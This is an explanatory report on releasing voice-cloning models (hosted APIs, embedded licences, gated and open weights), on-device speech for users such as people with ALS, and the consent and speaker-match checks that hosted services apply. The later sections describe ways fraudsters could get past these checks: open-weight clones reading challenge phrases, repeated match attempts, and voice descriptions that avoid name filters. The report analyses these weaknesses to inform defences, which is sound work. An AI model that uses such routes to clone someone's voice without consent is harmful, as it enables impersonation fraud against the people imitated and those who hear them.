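# Hosted APIs and On-Device Licensing for Voice Synthesis: Access, Monitoring and Control

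## What are the ways to release a voice-synthesis model?

Voice synthesis, or text-to-speech, is software that turns written text into spoken audio, as in navigation systems, screen readers, telephone menus and chatbots. Many current models can also clone a person's voice from a short recording and use it to speak new text. The developer of a voice-synthesis model can keep it on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, license copies to manufacturers and other customers, or put the model online for anyone to download. This choice largely determines what the developer can later learn about misuse and whether it can do anything to stop it.

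A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned from recordings. Anyone who has the weights and the code that runs them can generate speech without permission. Ways of releasing a model therefore differ mainly in where copies of the weights end up.

### How a model turns text into speech

Current voice-synthesis systems generally compress speech into a sequence of codes, predict new codes from text, and turn the predicted codes back into sound. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), the technical paper on a model by the French company Mistral AI, describes this process clearly.

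An encoder splits a voice sample of 3 to 30 seconds into frames, 12.5 per second, and reduces each frame to 37 whole numbers, called tokens. One token carries mostly the content of the speech, and the other 36 carry its sound. Ten seconds of recording, or 240,000 measurements of the sound wave, become about 4,600 tokens. A generator takes the tokens of the voice sample, followed by the new text, and predicts speech frame by frame until it produces an end marker. For each frame, the generator predicts the content token, and a smaller network turns random noise into the 36 sound tokens in eight steps. A decoder then converts the generated tokens into a sound wave.

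The model can imitate a stranger because of how its developers trained it. Each training example for Voxtral contained a reference recording, the transcript of a second recording, and the second recording, which the model had to produce. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scheme for a small model from the American company Zyphra, in which the reference is another clip of the same speaker. After millions of hours of this, the model has learned to continue in whatever voice comes first, so it can imitate a new person from a sample without further training.

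### The part that makes cloning possible

The speaker encoder reads the sample. In ZONOS3-Mini it is a separate network, which Zyphra trained independently of the generator, and it reduces a recording to 192 numbers that describe the voice. The model can also work directly from the coded recording, as Voxtral does, but the 192 numbers give a closer likeness. Clark and colleagues measured a speaker similarity of 81.2 out of 100 with them and 69.8 without.

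A preset voice comes with the product, and the user can choose it but not replace it. It needs no encoder on the user's side, because the developer runs the encoder once, on a recording it has the right to use, and ships the result. A developer can therefore release a model that speaks in preset voices but cannot clone new ones, as Mistral AI did with Voxtral. The public weights contain the generator and the decoder but not the encoder. According to vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide from an open-source project for running models, trying to clone a recording with the public version produces an error about missing encoder weights. The preset voices, 20 of them according to Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, work normally, and customers who want another voice have to use the company's hosted service.

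Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris, divided its release in the same way in July 2025. It published the weights of a model that imitates a voice from a ten-second sample, but withheld the network that processes the sample and supplied a collection of ready-made voices instead. Releasing a model therefore involves at least two decisions, because a developer can publish the speech synthesis without the voice cloning.

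### Eight forms of release

The table lists the forms of release from most closed to most open. "Requests" means the text that users want spoken and any voice samples they supply.

| Form of release | Who holds the weights | Who sees the requests | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer | The developer's own staff | Outsiders have none |
| Developer's own app | The developer | The developer | Yes, for one user or for all |
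| Hosted API | The developer | The developer and the business that built on the API | Yes, at any time |
| Customer's cloud account | The customer, on rented machines | The customer | Through the contract, or a licence check in the software |
| On-premise server | The customer, on its own machines | The customer | Through the contract, or a licence check in the software |
| Engine embedded in a product | The manufacturer, with a copy in every unit sold | Often nobody outside the device | For future units; seldom for units already sold |
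| Gated weights | Everyone who accepted the terms and downloaded | Whoever runs the copy | For new downloads only |
| Open weights | Anyone | Whoever runs the copy | No |

In the first three forms, the provider keeps the model's weights. An app gives people a text box and a play button, while an API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software send requests to the model and get audio back. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can identify API users, limit how fast they send requests and block them at any time. One model can move through several of these forms. OpenAI used Voice Engine in its own app, then offered it through an API with six preset voices, and then let a few partners use it to clone voices, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024).

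Deployment in the customer's cloud account is the first option in which the weights leave the developer. The customer runs a licensed copy on machines rented from a cloud company or, in an on-premise deployment, on machines in its own building. A hospital might want this so that patients' details never reach the speech company. The developer can then no longer see the requests unless the contract or the software provides for reports. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examines the same question for published weights and finds that monitoring depends partly on where the model runs. A platform that specialises in hosting models knows which ones its customers run, and a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with it. A general cloud company that only rents out computers knows less, and no outside company can see what runs on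 a machine in somebody's office.

An embedded engine ends up one step further from the developer, because the customer passes copies on to its own buyers. Microsoft and ReadSpeaker, for instance, license speech engines that manufacturers build into products such as cars and medical devices. The licensor has a contract with the manufacturer but no dealings with the people who buy those products.

In practice, releasing weights behind a gate is close to releasing them openly. The gate is a web page that users must go through before they can download the files. To get Resemble AI's *Chatterbox TTS*, a family of small speech models, a user must log in to the model-sharing site Hugging Face and agree to share contact details. The gate for Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*, released in January 2026, also lists prohibited uses, including cloning a voice without explicit and lawful consent. According to Hugging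 Face's *Hub documentation*, a model's developers can reject a user at any time, even after accepting them. Rejection blocks the user's access to the page but does not remove files they have already downloaded. A gate also does not override a licence that allows redistribution. OpenEnsemble's *Pocket TTS*, for example, is an ungated third-party copy of the voice-cloning weights, which the model's Creative Commons licence permits.

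Developers often release a model in several ways at once. Mistral AI offers its speech models through a web playground, an API, custom deployments for large customers and downloadable weights. The label "open" or "closed" may therefore apply to only some of a model's parts or versions.

### Offline, redistributable and open-weight

Discussions of on-device speech often run together three properties that have little to do with each other.

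A car that reads out directions in a tunnel is running speech synthesis offline, meaning that the computation happens in the car itself. The driver owns the car, which contains the model's weights, but has no right to copy them and usually no easy way to access them.

The car's manufacturer, unlike the driver, has a licence to redistribute the speech software. Its contract with the speech company lets it install the engine and certain voices in every car it sells. The licence covers only that manufacturer and those files, and does not let the public download them. Permission to distribute audio, such as a recorded safety announcement, is separate, and a customer can easily have one permission without the other.

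Voxtral is open-weight, so anyone may download it, but its Creative Commons licence rules out commercial use. Mistral AI attributes this restriction to the terms attached to the voice recordings it supplies with the model. Mistral AI lists in-vehicle systems among the model's uses, but a car manufacturer would need a separate agreement with the company to lawfully ship the public weights in the cars it sells. The downloadable model is also poorly suited to a dashboard because it needs a graphics processor with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. The usual commercial route is the API, which costs 1.6 US cents per thousand characters, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*. The same article says Mistral AI released earlier Voxtral models under a licence that allows commercial use.

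The confusion matters because the developer can respond to a breach much more easily in one case than in the other. If a manufacturer breaks its contract, the developer knows who is responsible and can stop supplying it. When an unknown person ignores the terms of a public download, the developer has only the licence text to rely on and usually doesn't know about the breach.

### Preset voices and the arrival of cloning

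Speech engines ran inside cars, phones and reading devices for decades without much public worry about impersonation, even though their makers could not hear the output. This was most likely because the voices were fixed. A malicious user could make an engine say anything, but only in the voice of a speaker the company had hired, which no victim would mistake for the voice of a daughter or a bank manager. Adding a particular person's voice required studio sessions and engineering work, normally with that person's cooperation.

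A model that can clone a voice from a short sample doesn't need the speaker's cooperation. *Voxtral TTS* needs only three seconds of audio, which is less than a voicemail greeting provides. The manufacturer no longer decides before shipping whom a product can imitate, because users can add any voice they can find a recording of.

For a while, hardware limits gave some protection, because good voice clones needed large models on servers. In November 2026, Clark and colleagues wrote that the leading on-device models gave up cloning quality to run in real time. Their own model, ZONOS3-Mini, largely closes that gap. It produces speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone, with the first sound in under 0.8 seconds. In a test on clean recordings in German, English, Spanish and Chinese, it scored 83.1 for speaker similarity, compared with 82.9 for ElevenLabs v4 and 85.0 for Cartesia Sonic 3.6, two commercial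 systems with closed weights. On everyday recordings, it got about 5% of words wrong, compared with 3% for ElevenLabs. The similarity score may slightly overstate its cloning quality, because Zyphra used the same scoring model in the last stage of training, though that stage raised the score by only 1.4 points on the full set of languages.

Developers and regulators can no longer assume that offline speech synthesis is limited to preset voices or bad imitations. An embedded engine with a locked list of voices may run on the same chip and sell under the same kind of licence as one with a speaker encoder, but the two call for quite different precautions.

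### Release as a scale

AI policy researchers now treat release as a range of options between closed and open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places generative systems from 2018 to 2022 on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open (including training data and all other components). More open release makes a system easier for outsiders to study and audit but gives the developer less control over risks.

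Solaiman treated gating as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting or downloads. Gating is much more effective on a hosted service, where the provider can revoke access. For downloads, Solaiman called gating unreliable as a technical mechanism, because people who have the weights can pass them on, but still counted it as a barrier to sharing. None of the six levels describes an engine licensed for use inside a product. The weights leave the developer's hands and the developer cannot see how they are used, as with a downloadable release, but there is also a contract with a known, paying customer, as with a hosted one. Licensing therefore does not fit well on a single scale from closed to open.

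*Beyond Release* adds that making a component available does not make it usable. Solaiman and colleagues group the practical obstacles into three kinds: resourcing, which covers hardware and cost; technical usability, such as whether there is a simple interface; and utility, such as which languages a model handles. Their examples are large language models, for which resourcing is a serious barrier. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least eight specialised processors, at a cost of about $200,000.

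Cost keeps many people from running a published large language model privately, but that barrier has nearly gone for voice models. Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* has 100 million parameters and runs about six times faster than real time on two processor cores of a MacBook Air. It starts with a one-line command and can clone a voice from an ordinary sound file.

### Why publishing weights cannot be undone

A developer can turn a hosted service into a download at any time, but Kapoor and colleagues note that "open release of model weights is irreversible." The developer can ask the sites that carry the files to take them down, which stops some further copying, but it cannot revoke existing copies, and their owners can pass them on. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by a US government telecommunications agency, gives the example of a language model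 that Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

Weights can also become public against the developer's will. Stability AI first released its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted version in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman. Any release that puts weights on other people's machines, including a licensed one, carries some risk of a leak, and a contract with the customer who lost the files cannot undo it.

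Small models are even harder to recall. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive takedown requests. Its report dealt with models of tens of billions of parameters. The smallest tested version of ZONOS3-Mini takes up 0.66 gigabytes, so a person can keep it on a phone without ever renting a server. Cloned voices are even easier to share than models. Pocket TTS can save a cloned voice as a separate file, which anyone with the model can load without the original recording.

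How much a developer gives up by irreversibly releasing a model for download depends on what others have already published. Kapoor and colleagues judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing tools make possible. By that measure, the first good voice-cloning model that anyone could download mattered much more than the tenth will, although neither developer can recall its model.

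## Why do buyers and users want speech made on their own device?

A speech engine that runs locally works without a connection, keeps the text it reads private, and can keep working after its supplier closes. Sellers also promise faster responses and lower costs, but both depend heavily on the product. A company can get several of these benefits from a server in its own building, but this doesn't help someone using a phone on a train.

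### Speaking without a connection

According to Picovoice, which sells its own on-device engine, Cerence's speech software for cars uses cloud voices when the car has a connection and an embedded engine when it does not. A slightly worse voice for a few minutes does a driver little harm, but it matters much more to people who cannot speak without the software.

The research review *Communication Support for People with ALS* reports that 80 to 95% of people with ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease, eventually can't meet their daily needs with natural speech. Many then use a communication aid, a device or app that speaks the words they type or select. A voice from a hosted service stops working when the connection fails. The app Spoken then switches to a voice built into the phone. Spoken's *What is a fallback voice?* describes this voice as lower in quality and says most Samsung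 phones have only one enabled by default, so it may have the wrong accent or gender. Users who don't pay after the free trial get the fallback voice even when they are online.

For some users, an unfamiliar voice is more than an inconvenience because they have come to regard a synthetic voice as their own. *Making my voice and owning its future* (Preece, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens. Jamie Preece, the first author, has cerebral palsy and chose a preset voice called Graham because it was the least unsuitable one on the device. Twelve years later he dreams in that voice and would not change it, even for one with a Yorkshire accent closer to his own: "Because to me, it is now my voice." Preset voices like this are easy to supply offline. The communication-aid maker Tobii Dynavox offers more than 350 for download, according to its *AAC voice options*.

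### Banked voices and hosted clones

People who expect to lose their speech can record it in advance, a practice called voice banking, and have a company build a synthetic version. *Voice banking services* (2025), by the MND Association, a British patient organisation, compares offline and hosted options. Acapela's banked voices work offline and cost about £90 a year or £895 outright, though people with motor neurone disease (MND) can get funding. ElevenLabs provides its voice clones free, but they need a connection to generate speech. Users can download phrases they have already generated, such as everyday requests, but must be online to say a new sentence in that voice.

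A hosted clone often sounds better than a traditional banked voice. Scott-Morgan Foundation's *ElevenLabs Voice Cloning FAQs* describes traditional banked voices as monotone and recognisably synthetic, and ElevenLabs clones as often indistinguishable from the person. The foundation recommends that people with ALS make both kinds of voice if they can. The free ElevenLabs plan covers 500,000 characters a month, or about 16,000 a day, which is probably enough for someone who has to type every sentence.

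*Banking on My Voice* (Barry and El-Wahsh, 2025) gives an example of what the better model can do. Ian Barry, an Australian film director with motor neurone disease, recorded 50 phrases for a voice-banking program in 2024, after almost a decade of declining speech. The resulting voice was as slow and blurred as his own had become. A year later, ElevenLabs used a short recording from before the disease to produce a voice close to the one he had then.

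Cloning a voice from an old recording, which helped Barry, no longer requires a hosted service. Harvey (2026), in *Meet Pocket TTS*, suggests that a person with ALS could bank their voice on a laptop with Kyutai's small model and keep it in a private file. It is less clear whether the result would sound as good as a hosted clone, and the person would need a communication aid that can use it.

### When the provider closes or withdraws a voice

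Hosted voices can disappear for business reasons unrelated to their users. Meta bought PlayHT, a speech company with a widely used API, in July 2025. By the end of that month, PlayHT's voices had stopped working in AudioStack, an audio-production service built partly on them, according to the customer notice *30th July 2025* (Coyle, 2025). PlayHT's API shut down completely on 31 December, and users lost their accounts and voice clones with no direct way to move them, according to ElevenLabs' *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*. ElevenLabs is a competitor seeking PlayHT's former customers, but AudioStack had no such motive for reporting the loss.

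Replica Studios, an Australian provider of voices for games and films, ended its service on 30 June 2025, according to MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down*. In the forum thread *Replica Studios close down*, a hobbyist with a quarter-finished animation project wrote that it was now "dead" because there was no way to record the remaining lines in the same voices. Users could still use audio they had already saved.

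A provider that stays in business can also withdraw individual voices. The video company SundaySky removed several expired voices from its library in January 2025 but left them in customers' existing videos, according to the company's *On January 15, 2025, several AI voices expired*. This is a reasonable compromise for a marketing video, but it would not help someone like Preece, who needs the voice to say new things.

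The University of Iowa's *Voice Banking Guide* (2025) recommends that people download their banked voice and keep copies in several places, including at least one offline. It found only two services, ModelTalker and SpeakUnique, that said they would keep storing a voice after the customer bought it. Even a local copy may stop working if a subscription ends, if the software has to check its licence online, or if a new operating system cannot run it.

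### Privacy of text and recordings

A hosted service receives every sentence it reads aloud. For a bank, that can include customers' balances, and for a person using a communication aid, it includes everything they say to their doctor or partner. A local engine can produce the same speech without sending the text to anyone.

de Pender (2026), in *Beyond the Cloud*, makes this case for both ReadSpeaker's embedded engines and its software for customers' own servers. The two differ in what the customer can see, because text sent to a hospital's server is visible to the hospital, while text spoken by a patient's own device need not be. De Pender also claims that operating on-premise satisfies the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. That goes too far, because the law also covers how the hospital or bank itself handles personal data, but having one fewer company involved does make compliance simpler.

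Local cloning also protects the voice recording. Users of a hosted service have to upload a sample and depend on the provider to store it securely and delete it when asked. With Pocket TTS, the sample can stay on the user's laptop.

Local synthesis keeps only the last step on the device, however. If a voice assistant gets its answers from a hosted language model, the conversation has left the device before the speech engine reads the reply aloud.

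### How the models became small enough

Developers have made speech models smaller partly by training them to reproduce the speech that larger models generate from text. *Antalia-2 Mini* (2026) describes a Turkish model with 7.6 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), trained entirely on speech from a model about 300 times larger. The model runs in a browser or on Android, though its developers had not yet measured its speed on a real phone.

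A second method, quantization, stores each weight less precisely to save space. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) applies it to a model with 601 million parameters in its main part. With most of its weights stored in four bits, the whole model takes up about 570 megabytes and runs on an Apple M2 processor using at most 1.2 gigabytes of memory.

The smallest models can run on very small chips, but their speech quality suffers. In *sanoTTS*, Thapa (2026) fitted a model with 567,008 parameters into 680 kilobytes and ran it on an ESP32-S3, a small chip for household gadgets and similar devices. It produced 4.5 seconds of speech in about one second. The quality was poor, scoring 2.54 on an automatic measure, compared with 4.68 for the larger model it learned from. When the chip also handled the text processing, a speech recogniser got 18.5% of the words wrong.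 A version with 1.45 million parameters, meant for browsers and desktop computers, scored 4.13, so much of the loss comes from shrinking the model to fit the smallest chips.

Pocket TTS is much larger, but Kyutai ran it on a graphics chip and found that it gained nothing. Other developers have since adapted it for web browsers and the Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer. Harvey reports that it gets 1.84% of words wrong, a lower rate than the competing models in the same comparison, including some that are seven times its size.

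### Response time

Avoiding the trip to a server saves time only if the local engine is fast enough. Picovoice tested ten local engines and four companies' cloud services in about 200 simulated conversations with a voice assistant. The table shows five of the local engines, all running on the same desktop processor. The delay is the time from the language model's first piece of text to the first sound, and the last column shows how many processor cores the engine needs to generate speech as fast as it plays.

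| Engine | Model size | Peak memory | Delay before speech | Cores needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (Picovoice) | 8 MB | 41 MB | 0.11 s | 0.07 |
| Piper | 61 MB | 2.6 GB | 1.72 s | 0.35 |
| Pocket TTS | 242 MB | 610 MB | 1.71 s | 0.37 |
| Kokoro | 341 MB | 2.0 GB | 3.66 s | 1.28 |
| Chatterbox Turbo | 2,980 MB | 7.5 GB | 48.3 s | 13.4 |

The fastest cloud service, from ElevenLabs, took 0.34 seconds, while Amazon's took 1.54 and Microsoft's 1.58. Picovoice's own local engine was faster than all three, but the other local engines in the table were slower than any of them. Local speech is therefore faster only with some engines.

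Picovoice published its code and data, but chose a test that suits its product. Orca starts speaking while the language model is still generating text, whereas many engines wait for more of it. Kyutai reports a delay of about 0.2 seconds for Pocket TTS, a fraction of Picovoice's figure. The difference may come partly from waiting for text and partly from the hardware. Kyutai's figure is probably a better guide for a satnav or screen reader, where the text is usually ready in advance.

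The speed of local speech is more predictable because it does not depend on the network or on how many other customers are using the service. An on-premise server gives much of the same benefit inside a building with a good internal network.

### Cost at volume

Hosted services usually charge by the character, so the bill grows with use. Suppose a manufacturer sells one million devices and each speaks 2,000 characters a day, or roughly two minutes of speech. Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) lists a price of $0.016 per thousand characters for Voxtral. At that price, the speech would cost $32,000 a day, or about $11.7 million a year ($11.68 per device).

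A local engine has different costs:

- **Licence fee.** ReadSpeaker's depends on the number of licences, the length of the contract, the languages and the quality of the voices, according to Picovoice. ReadSpeaker does not publish its prices.
- **Storage and memory.** One of ReadSpeaker's embedded voices takes up 6 to 35 megabytes, which few products would notice. Pocket TTS needs 242 megabytes of storage and 610 of memory, and a cheap device might need a more expensive chip to run it.
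- **Processor time.** At the speed Picovoice measured, Pocket TTS would use one core for about 45 seconds a day to produce two minutes of speech. That costs the manufacturer nothing, but it uses the owner's battery.
- **Updates.** Sending a new copy of Pocket TTS to every device would mean transferring 242 terabytes, and the manufacturer would also have to test it on each type of hardware.

In this example, the local engine is cheaper if these costs are less than $11.68 per device per year. For a device that speaks only 50 characters a day, the hosted service would cost about 29 cents a year, and a licence might well cost more.

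The result also depends on which hosted model the manufacturer would otherwise use. At the prices in Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, the same amount of speech would cost $73 million a year from ElevenLabs' v3 model but only about $475,000 from a hosted copy of Kokoro, a small open-weight model. Large customers can probably also negotiate discounts. Cost is therefore a good reason to avoid an expensive API, but it doesn't always justify moving the engine onto the device. An on-premise licence can also replace charges per character with a fixed fee, but only for devices that can reach the server.

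### The remaining quality gap

Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, plays listeners two recordings of the same text without naming the models and asks which sounds more natural. It converts the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In a summer 2026 ranking, the leading hosted model, Simba 3.2, had 1,229 points and Kokoro, which has 82 million parameters, had 1,055. By the usual Elo formula, listeners would prefer Simba about 73% of the time.

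That is a clear gap, but Kokoro came out in January 2025 and still scores higher than many older hosted voices. Microsoft's Azure Neural, from 2018, had 1,026 points, and Amazon's Polly Neural, from 2019, had 879. Voxtral, which has about 50 times as many parameters as Kokoro, scored 1,070, close enough to Kokoro's score that the margins of error overlap. The ranking does not include Pocket TTS, Orca or the embedded engines from ReadSpeaker and Cerence, so it does not show how good the engines licensed to manufacturers are.

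Developers' own comparisons can differ from independent ones. In *Voxtral TTS*, listeners who had a preference chose Voxtral over ElevenLabs v3 55% of the time when the models had to infer the emotion from the text. The independent Artificial Analysis ratings imply that listeners would choose ElevenLabs v3 over Voxtral about 64% of the time. The two tests used different texts and voices, so both results could be right, but the independent one is a safer guide for a buyer.

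The size of the gap also depends on the task. For Hume AI, which sells voice models, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) collected 785,679 ratings of speech from 31 system configurations in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*. Kokoro scored highest for keeping its voice stable over long passages, with 3.54 out of 5, only 0.01 ahead of the hosted Cartesia Sonic 3.5. Google's hosted Gemini models led in acting, expressiveness and accurate reading of difficult content such as drug names and codes. Ayllon and colleagues note that some systems keep a consistent voice but barely attempt the laughter, screams or changes of mood in a script.

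Flat delivery can matter much more to a person who uses a synthetic voice all day than to a driver listening to a satnav. Preece and colleagues quote Colin Portnuff, an engineer with motor neurone disease, who was beginning to identify with his synthetic voice in 2006. But he wanted to be able to sound sarcastic, humble or sexy, and said he would readily "toss out the voice I use" for a more expressive one.

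## What can a hosted service check, record and stop?

The operator of a hosted voice service sees each request and can refuse it, log it or close the account afterwards. How well these controls work depends on whether the operator can tell an honest request from a dishonest one, and the two often look alike.

Suppose an audiobook publisher wants to clone the voice of a narrator it has hired, and a fraudster wants to clone a stranger's voice from an online video. Both upload half a minute of clear speech and ask for a matching voice.

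### Deciding who may clone

OpenAI offers cloning from recordings only to "eligible customers", who have to go through its sales team, and each organisation can create at most 20 such voices. Microsoft approves only certain uses of its cloning feature, personal voice. But Speechify, a text-to-speech company, lets any customer on a paid plan clone a voice, according to its *Voice cloning consent*, while an attempt from a free account produces an error.

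Requiring customers to talk to a salesperson will put off many fraudsters, and it gives the provider a company name to look up. Payment details help less, because criminals can use stolen cards. A cap of 20 cloned voices leaves enough for a publisher and rules out a website that clones thousands of people, but it doesn't stop a fraudster who needs only one voice.

A provider can also restrict cloning by location. Google's Gemini 3.8 speech models, released in September 2026, can clone voices, but the company's AI Studio website does not offer cloning in Illinois, Texas, the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland or India. Actu Alt Plus' *Clonage de voix chez Google* (2026) lists these places and notes that Google gave no reason. The block appears to depend on where the customer is, so it would not stop a customer in Canada from cloning the voice of someone in Paris.

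Approval is also weak evidence of who is using the account on a given day. A customer's software sends a password, called an API key, with each request, and OpenAI tells customers to keep this key on a trusted server. If a thief copies the publisher's key, the thief's requests arrive under the publisher's name.

### Consent read aloud

The publisher must next record its narrator's consent. OpenAI supplies a sentence in each of 16 languages, in which the speaker says the voice is theirs and agrees to let OpenAI make a synthetic model of it. The service rejects a recording that departs from the script. Microsoft has speakers state their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice, so a recording made for one company would name the wrong company if another submitted it. OpenAI's sentence names only OpenAI, so the same recording would suit any of its customers.

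Neither statement includes a purpose, so if a narrator reads one for a series of children's books, the recording covers advertisements too. Any narrower limit has to be in the narrator's contract with the publisher, which the provider probably never sees.

Speechify used to accept much weaker evidence. The customer's software sent the speaker's name and email address, and Speechify took the customer's word for the rest. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the replacement, introduced in a version of the API dated 13 September 2026:

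1. The customer's software sends the speaker's full name and gets back a phrase, which works only once and soon expires.
2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud, and the software sends in that recording together with the voice sample.
3. Speechify transcribes the recording, compares it with the phrase, and checks that the speaker is the person in the sample.
4. If everything matches, Speechify creates the voice and keeps the recording as evidence of consent.

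Ten days later the company switched off the old method for every customer. It normally allows 12 months for such a change, but it called cloning a voice without checking that the speaker had agreed "a safety liability".

If a provider always asks speakers to read the same sentence, a fraudster can persuade someone to read it under a pretext, or obtain a recording they made for somebody else, and use it months later. If the provider chooses a new phrase each time, an old recording is very unlikely to contain it.

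The check does not stop a fraudster who already has a clone from elsewhere. They can type the phrase into an open-weight model such as Pocket TTS and submit the resulting audio. Although they can already imitate the victim, they may still want the hosted service because it may offer a closer likeness or a voice agent that can hold a conversation.

*Voice Cloning with Consent*, a proposal for automating these checks, recommends recording the consent sentence directly from a microphone instead of accepting uploads. OpenAI and Microsoft both accept uploaded files. Requiring a microphone makes cheating harder, though software can feed a file to a web browser as if someone were speaking. The proposal also notes that some models can clone a voice from a single sentence, so a stolen consent recording may be enough to copy the speaker's voice. Providers that store these recordings have to protect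 them as carefully as the voice samples.

### Services that take the user's word

*Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a hosted Turkish voice service from PatientDesk AI that offers two kinds of voice clone with very different safeguards.

For a "professional" clone, the company trains a small addition to its model on one to five minutes of speech. The speaker has to read aloud, in the browser, a sentence drawn at random from about three million combinations. The sentence expires after 15 minutes. A speech recogniser checks the words, and a speaker-matching system compares the voice with the uploaded recordings.

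To make an "instant" clone in PatientDesk AI, the user uploads 3 to 30 seconds of speech and states that the speaker has agreed. The system saves this statement with the voice but does not verify it. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that the statement is the only safeguard against misuse, and they plan to add a live check.

The company treats professional and instant clones differently because professional clones are closer copies, but the difference is not enormous. On a scale where identical voices would score 1, professional clones scored about 0.77 for similarity to the real speaker and instant clones about 0.65. An instant clone may be good enough for a fraudster to deceive someone over a bad phone line.

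If a user misuses the service, their declaration shows that they knew the rule. This makes it easier for the provider to close the account and harder for the user to claim a misunderstanding. The declaration will not stop the fraudster in the example, who will tick the box anyway.

| Service | What the speaker has to read | Speaker match |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, voices from recordings | One fixed sentence per language | Yes |
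| Microsoft, personal voice | A statement naming the speaker and the company | Not mentioned in the consent instructions |
| Speechify | A single-use phrase | Yes |
| Alania-2, professional clone | A random sentence, valid for 15 minutes | Yes |
| Alania-2, instant clone | Nothing | No |

Google's check resembles OpenAI's. Customers must supply a 30-second voice sample and a recording of the voice's owner giving spoken consent, and the system compares the two before it creates the voice, according to *Google’s new Gemini TTS models can clone a voice from 30 seconds* (Constantin, 2026).

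### How far to trust a speaker match

A speaker match turns each of two recordings into a list of numbers, as a speaker encoder does, and measures how close the lists are. The provider chooses how similar they must be to count as a match. Raising this threshold rejects more impostors but also more honest customers.

PatientDesk AI tested its check on recordings from 13 people, with 84 pairs of recordings from the same person and 2,460 pairs from different people. Saygili and colleagues report that, at the chosen threshold of 0.45, the check rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of impostors, or about 11 of the 2,460 pairs. The 0.5% figure is doubtful because it cannot be a simple count, since a single rejection among 84 pairs would be 1.2%.

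An error rate of 0.45% is low for one attempt by a random stranger, but a determined fraudster can try repeatedly. If 50 different people each had an independent 0.45% chance of passing as the victim, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one succeeded. The fraudster could also look for a helper who sounds like the victim. Limiting the number of failed attempts is a simple defence against both.

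Cloned speech is a more serious problem than human impostors. If the consent check uses the same scale as PatientDesk AI's tests of clone quality, even an instant clone, which scores about 0.65, would comfortably clear the 0.45 threshold. The company's API refuses to speak any pending challenge sentence, so nobody can use an unverified instant clone to get a professional one. This blocks the most obvious route, but the company cannot block a clone made with someone else's model.

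The check can also turn away people who are entitled to use the voice. Ian Barry, the film director with motor neurone disease, might fail because his speech now might not match the old recording used to make his clone, or because a transcription program might not recognise the phrase. Speechify requires consent from the person in the sample, so a family can't use it to recreate a dead relative's voice. To serve these people, a provider needs staff who can review cases and make exceptions, which takes longer and gives fraudsters a chance to deceive the staff.

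### Voices made from a description

Customers can avoid the consent check by describing a voice in words. OpenAI offers this feature to all API customers, with a limit of 100 voices per organisation, and requires no recording. A customer might request a warm adult voice with an American accent and a medium pitch. The rules forbid children's voices and any request to imitate a named person, a public figure or a fictional character.

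When a voice is generated from a written description, there is no speaker whose consent the provider could ask for. The result could still resemble a real person. A filter can catch a celebrity's name, but a user could leave it out, describe the celebrity's pitch, accent and rasp, and adjust the description until the voice came close. OpenAI suggests changing one quality at a time and listening again, which would help this user as well as honest customers.

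Describing a voice is a much less direct way to copy it than uploading a sample, and it probably works badly for private individuals, whose voices few people could describe precisely enough. Google also seems to consider it less risky. Actu Alt Plus reports that customers in France can still design a voice from a description, although they cannot copy one through AI Studio.

### What the customer gets back

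Once the publisher's request has passed, the provider stores the new voice and returns an ID, a short code that stands for it. The publisher then sends the ID with each piece of text, and the voice itself stays on the provider's servers.

The ID lets the provider see which account uses the voice and how often, and disable that voice without closing the account. But the speaker takes part only in creating the voice. If the publisher uses the ID next year for a book the narrator has never heard of, the provider does not ask the narrator again.

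Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* describes two ways to hold a cloned voice. By default, Google stores up to 200 custom voices per project and deletes any that go unused for a year. A customer who asks Google not to store the voice instead receives a key that stops working after seven days.

The short-lived key limits the damage if someone steals it and leaves fewer voices in Google's storage. It may also leave Google with less to search if a person later asks whether anyone has cloned their voice. To keep using the voice, the customer presumably has to resubmit the recordings each week, which at least repeats the check.

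### Reading the text

The provider can read every script before turning it into speech, so it could refuse one that asks for a bank customer's password or tells voters the wrong date for an election. OpenAI forbids impersonation and refers customers to its usage policies, but its guide to custom voices does not list any texts the service will refuse. The only refusal Saygili and colleagues describe is for challenge sentences.

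Screening is difficult because the provider knows what the voice will say but usually not who will hear it, and the words often don't reveal their purpose. "Mum, I've had an accident and I need money" could be part of a scam, a radio play or a bank's training course on fraud.

A hosted service may receive only a small piece of a conversation at a time. For voice agents, Google advises developers to make a separate speech request for each turn. One request might contain a greeting, the next a question about the weather, and the fifth a request for a transfer. To detect a fraud, the provider would have to piece the requests together, which means keeping them at least until the call ends.

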